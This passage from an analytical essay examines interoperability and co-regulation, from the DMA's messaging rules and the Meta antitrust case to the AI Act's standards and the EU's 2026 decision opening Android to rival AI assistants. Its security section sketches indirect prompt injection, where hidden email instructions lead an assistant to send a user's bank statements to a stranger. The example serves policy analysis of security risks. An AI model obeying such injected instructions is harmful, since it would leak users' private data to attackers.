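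The legislators left out social networks, the service that most concerned Brown and Marsden, and applied the duty to a different service. Scott Morton (2024) recounts in *It's time for the European Union to rethink personal social networking*, a brief for the think tank Bruegel, that the Commission had considered including social networks in 2020. She observes that the Act had brought little new competition to social networking and recommends extending the duty.

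Competitors have been slow to use it. In September 2025, Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* reported that few outside services had connected despite the gatekeepers' formal compliance. Two connected that November: BirdyChat, which combines messaging with work tools, and Haiket, a voice-based service with live transcription. Other companies had expressed interest but had not connected by the time of the Commission's review. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, notes that users of Signal, a private messaging app, still cannot message people on WhatsApp. This may not be Meta's doing, because the duty applies only if a competitor asks to connect.

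Computing's *WhatsApp announces interoperability with other messaging apps thanks to DMA* explains that WhatsApp's users must also switch on "third-party chats" before they can exchange messages with other apps. This respects their privacy but greatly weakens the remedy. If only a fifth of Maya's 190 contacts switched the option on, she could still reach 38 of them, or 48 of 200 people including her ten friends on the rival service. The Commission takes the two launches as proof of demand but considers it too soon to judge the effect of Article 7. That caution seems fair, although two small newcomers are weak evidence of demand from users.

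In April 2026 the Commission decided that it was also too early to extend the duty to social networks. It relied partly on an outside study that found limited demand and greater technical difficulty than in messaging. *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (MLex, 2026) reports that the study also saw a risk that strong market positions would become further entrenched, as Thierer had warned. The digital rights group EFF objected in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026). It responded to the concern about complexity by noting that networks such as Mastodon already communicate through a shared protocol, ActivityPub. It also argued that people will not seek alternatives in large numbers until they see progress towards interoperability. This argument about demand has some merit, because few people ask for a service they have never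 been able to try. But it also makes the case for a mandate hard to disprove, since advocates can explain away any lack of interest.

The Act does less for user participation. Meta drafts the reference offer, and the Commission then discusses compliance with the company and interested third parties. The Commission holds public workshops, but according to its review, civil society groups and academics have called strongly for more transparency. Users can comment once the gatekeeper has designed the system, but Brown and Marsden wanted them to be involved before that.

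### Was Facebook's monopoly durable?

The case for acting early depends on how long dominance lasts. Brown and Marsden wrote that Facebook's "monopoly is now durable" and gave little weight to the fall of MySpace, its predecessor. Thierer replied that millions of people managed perfectly well without Facebook, using Twitter, LinkedIn, email and the telephone.

In a related American case, the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, alleging that it had monopolised "personal social networking services". Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in November 2025, after a trial. He ruled that the agency had to prove a current monopoly and had not done so, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was still asking an appeals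 court to reinstate the lawsuit. The US Chamber of Commerce is among those urging the court to refuse, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

The ruling supports Thierer, since TikTok became a serious competitor without any right to connect to Facebook. But it does not settle the matter, because the judge decided only whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, and the company could have done a great deal of harm in the twelve years before that. Meta had also bought two of its most likely challengers. And TikTok competes largely by showing people videos from strangers, so it matters less where their friends are. Meta has moved in the same direction. It says in its reply to the appeal, covered in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's.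 If those figures are right, interoperability between friends would now open up a smaller part of the market than it would have in 2013.

### The EU, Britain and Australia

Brown and Marsden returned to the subject with Rob Nicholls in *Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets* (2025), which compares three jurisdictions. They call interoperability "an effective behavioral remedy for digital platform dominance", meaning one that changes how a company behaves without breaking it up. They trace the idea in European and Australian regulation back to the 1990s and remark on a "curious lack of enforcement" in the 2000s.

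In 2022, when the British and Australian plans were still proposals, the Australian law firm Allens compared them with the EU's approach. The EU's legislation sets the same obligations for all gatekeepers, while Britain and Australia favoured more targeted rules. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 now lets the competition authority write requirements for an individual company. This is closer than the EU's approach to the book's proposal, in which competition authorities impose the duties. It also partly answers Thierer's point about optimal interoperability, because the authority can adjust a requirement to one service and revise it later, but it gives the company more to lobby over.

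Australia has moved more slowly. Its competition regulator finished a long inquiry into digital platforms in 2025. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, summarises the final report as finding that the country's existing law, which reacts after harm, is too slow and ineffective. Brown and Marsden made the same complaint twelve years earlier, but few other governments have acted on it. In 2025 the ICLE, an American research centre that opposes such rules, counted only Germany, Japan and Britain as having adopted regimes similar to the EU's, and noted that the United States had rejected that approach.

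"Effective" is a strong word for the 2025 article, given how little experience there is to draw on. Marsden was more cautious in his 2018 paper, *Prosumer law and network platform regulation*. He looked back to the railways and telegraphs of the 1840s and concluded that governments had regulated network platforms for hundreds of years, "generally unsuccessfully".

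## How far does the framework apply to AI regulation?

Brown and Marsden designed prosumer law for the Internet of 2013. Both have since written about AI, with Marsden concentrating on co-regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation?*, Marsden and Cantero Gamito examine the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to how risky their use is. They credit co-regulation with flexibility and with drawing on experts, but warn of conflicts of interest, weak accountability and a lack of competence to assess human rights. *Regulating Code* raises similar concerns about self-regulation and capture. The legal setting is new, because the Act leaves technical detail to approved standards bodies, whereas Internet engineers wrote their protocols as a form of self-regulation. Marsden and Cantero Gamito trace the Act's scheme to European consumer law.

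*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, discusses who should answer for harm when several companies contribute to one AI system. One example is a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer. Its developer buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments, then sells the combined product to hospitals. A hospital that finds a fault may be unable to fix it, so Brown wants regulators to require information to flow down the chain and complaints to flow back up. He repeats the book's concern about concentration, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. He also suggests that governments may need to set security conditions when they buy AI, much as he and Marsden wanted them to favour open standards when buying software. The book did not set out in such detail how to divide responsibility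 along a supply chain.

The 2025 article by Brown and colleagues is closest to prosumer law. It ends by discussing how regulators can ensure greater competition in emerging digital platforms, "especially AI", and what role interoperability should play. This discussion extends the economic half of the book's proposal to AI.

### Co-regulation in the AI Act

The AI Act classes software for ranking job applicants, for example, as high-risk. A company that sells such software must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible, but the Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write that detail, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts it.

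According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method but must show that it satisfies the Act. Companies selling recruitment software assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector, so the content of the standard matters a great deal. The Commission can also write specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver or do not adequately protect fundamental rights.

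The standards are late. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, blames their complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the time a large committee takes to agree. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure allowing drafts that do well in public consultation to skip the final vote. The first important standard, on quality management, was still unpublished in June 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gave 4 August as its publication date and listed it as "not harmonized", so it did not yet give companies a presumption of conformity.

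The EU therefore postponed the duties, which were to apply to systems like the recruitment software from August 2026. An amendment in force since July moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The legislature had finished its part and had to wait for the technical rules, whereas in the events Brown and Marsden described in 2013, code changed first and legislation came last.

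Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can instead rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and 13 independent experts led it. About a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment on successive drafts, though model providers also had their own workshops with the drafting chairs. The final code, published in July 2025, covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

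The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply to providers whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while Meta, which did not sign, has to use other means. The Commission enforces the duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This route comes closer than the other to what Brown and Marsden wanted, because civil society took part before the rules were final and a public authority can enforce them. It still does not give users real power, since participants could comment on the drafts but the experts decided what went in.

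### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Suppose the recruitment software wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified applicants overall but 8 per cent of those with a disability. Engineers can measure that gap, but whether it is tolerable is a question about discrimination, and people would normally expect a legislature or a court to decide it. Under the Act, a technical committee may decide it when writing a standard on risk management, or may let the company choose its own threshold.

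Marsden and Cantero Gamito make this objection in the 2024 version of their paper. They doubt that technical experts are equipped to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, and they criticise the poor representation of civil society in the process. European consumer groups and trade unions can attend CEN's committees, but the national standards bodies have the votes. The work has also been difficult to follow from outside. According to the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts came out for comment, people needed access to committee meetings or had to search through fragments of minutes to get a clear picture. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency of the two standards bodies and the mix of expertise in JTC 21.

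Smith, by contrast, describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Both descriptions can be true, because a committee can draw members from many countries and industries and still include few people who know human rights law or can afford to attend years of meetings. Under pressure from a legal deadline, the standards bodies put speed ahead of participation, and their shortcut of October 2025 makes the problem slightly worse. If a draft skips the final vote, CEN and CENELEC hold the consultation comments over for the next version. A disability group could make a good point about the 8 per cent, and companies might still build to the first version.

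### Opening Android to rival assistants

The Digital Markets Act applies to AI more directly than its drafters may have expected. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services the same access to its operating system as its own services have, free of charge. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how this applies to AI assistants on Google's Android. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already run on Android as ordinary apps, but Google kept many of the system's deeper functions almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini.

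The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may give access only to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity conditions. The table is based on the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
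| Wake word | Open when the user says a chosen phrase | No |
| Central data store | Read data that apps keep on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on the screen, location and other context | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Perform tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
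| Screen automation | Operate other apps in the background as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change the phone's settings | Yes |
| Installed AI models | Use models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano | No |
| Its own AI models | Run them on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

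The user must consent in every case. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open the features, and an extra year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services.

Certification is the most disputed part. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and start accepting applications on 1 May, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. But the competition scholar Alba Ribera Martínez points out in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) that Google still keeps a lot of control. It defines the conditions, approves the outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant on evidence of serious and immediate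 harm to users. A public authority now supervises the rules, unlike with the old AdWords terms, but Google still sets conditions for its own competitors.

The Commission argues that it should act now because assistants are becoming a main way of using a phone, and around 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a Bruegel paper on the April draft, also points to the history of Google's search engine. An American court found in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36 per cent of search revenue for default placement. Without access to users, rivals could not collect the queries they needed to improve. Scott Morton fears the same will happen with assistants, since most people use only one phone and a company can learn from its users' requests. A conventional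 competition case might end too late to prevent this. Brown and Marsden made the same argument against relying on essential facilities law.

The prediction is plausible but unproven. Scott Morton acknowledges that competition among AI companies is arguably more robust than it was in search when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. Google says tens of millions of people already use rival assistants on Android every day. This suggests that a rival can attract users without deep access, but it doesn't show that they will stay once Gemini can book a table or find a flight number for them and the rival cannot. Scott Morton also argues that guaranteed access would draw AI investment to Europe, but investment depends on much besides phones.

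### The security and privacy objections

Suppose Maya asks her AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send her bank statements to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the assistant can only read that message, the worst result may be a misleading summary, but if it can also search her files and operate her other apps, it might send the statements.

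Google's security executives use this kind of attack to argue against the measures. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, welcome the certification of some features but object that it does not cover live microphone, camera and screen data. They also complain that users will be able to bypass certification and grant an unapproved app powers such as screen automation. This objection is serious because fraudsters are good at persuading people to press "allow". The Commission relies heavily on consent, which works less well when people do not understand what they are agreeing to.

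Their complaint about outside certifiers is weaker. They say these bodies could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". This seems inconsistent with the provisions Ribera Martínez cites, which let Google approve the certifiers and revoke certifications. An outside body could perhaps pass an assistant that Google had not examined, but Google would have approved that body and could act against the assistant later.

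Apple (2026) attacked the April draft in similar terms, calling it a large-scale security and privacy experiment on European users. It argued that Google would have no means of excluding bad actors, although Scott Morton reads the same draft as allowing eligibility conditions. The final decision addresses part of Apple's criticism by spelling out certification and suspension. Apple also proposed that rival assistants instead send requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out the permitted ones. This could limit the damage from a hijacked assistant, but every rival would depend on how well and how readily the phone's own agent carried out its requests.

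Google and Apple both have a lot at stake. Google's Gemini competes with the assistants that Google would be vetting. Apple declares a "significant interest" because its iPhone system falls under the same article, and it has held back its new Siri in Europe. Twelve outside experts signed Google's post, but several work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA, SGS and TrustCB, and would probably gain from stricter certification. These interests don't make the technical warning false. But Gemini is exposed to prompt injection too, so the danger is a much better reason to vet every powerful assistant carefully than to leave the vetting to Google.

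Other critics object to the law itself. ITIF (2026), an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, called the draft "de facto public utility regulation". *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, is more practical. It proposes opening ordinary app access to everyone but making deep access conditional on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The final decision also has tiers, but Google's own programme sets the conditions for the upper one. EPICENTER's version would tie access to a public standard that Google does not write, which is attractive even to supporters of the Digital Markets Act. But security standards for AI agents are at an early stage.

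Ribera Martínez makes the opposite criticism of the decision. In a 2025 decision on connecting devices such as headphones to iPhones, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from interoperability. It has now given Google some of that discretion, perhaps because it considers AI agents riskier than headphones. That distinction seems sensible, but the Commission will have to defend it in court. Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the newer decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which still lists it as under appeal. The action does not by itself suspend the deadlines. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google is also challenging an order to share search data with rivals, arguing that the Commission's anonymisation would not protect people's most personal questions.

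### Where the Internet analogy weakens

Brown and Marsden did not design their framework for AI assistants, so we can only infer how far it applies to them. Lock-in is different for assistants. Maya can change hers without asking any of her 190 contacts, because an assistant is useful to her whatever her friends use. She is more likely to be held back by her phone, which works better with Gemini, and by the record of her habits that her present assistant has built up. Interoperability with the phone addresses the first problem, and data portability could do much to solve the second. Portability may therefore be more useful here than it was for social networks. The Android decision is also more like Brown and Marsden's complaint about the apps that Facebook blocked than like connecting two networks.

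A larger limit is that easier switching does not make a model safe. It puts pressure on companies to improve things their customers notice, such as price, speed or an irritating privacy setting. Few customers can tell whether a model would help someone write malicious software, and the victims of that software may never have used the model, so they cannot switch away from it. Interoperability can also make models less safe, as the prompt injection example shows, because each new connection gives an attacker another way in. A government that wants both competition and safety therefore needs separate rules for each, and someone has to decide what happens when they conflict. Truth on the Market's *Opening Pandora's Interface*, a critical piece from before the April draft, asked how much security risk is too much in the name of interoperability. Prosumer law does not resolve that question, just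 as it did not resolve the privacy of Maya's contacts.

Co-regulation carries over to AI better, provided the state can check what companies tell it. To check messaging interoperability, an official can send a message from one service to another and see whether it arrives. Under the Android decision, Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Two competent testers could disagree about whether an assistant meets that condition, and an update might change the result a week later. Brown had warned in 2023 that AI models are so new and change so quickly that their features are hard to standardise or even specify precisely.

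The final decision makes compliance harder to check in other ways. Ribera Martínez notes that the April draft often required Google to provide a particular programming interface, which outsiders could test, whereas the final version more often requires an equivalent result. Google also has to prepare fewer of its compliance reports for publication. Competitors and researchers will therefore find it harder to spot problems, and the Commission will have to do more of the checking itself. Without engineers who can test a rival assistant against Gemini, the Commission would depend on Google's explanation of why the rival had failed. It would also depend on model providers' accounts of their own safety tests under the code of practice. Brown and Marsden wanted regulators to improve their technical training when the problem was congested broadband, and the need seems greater now.

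Brown and Marsden's advice about early participation is also immediately useful. When Google publishes its draft certification conditions in February 2027, the Commission and third parties will have three months before the final version is due. User groups could press for stricter limits on microphone access or a simpler way to appeal, though Google will already have written the first draft.
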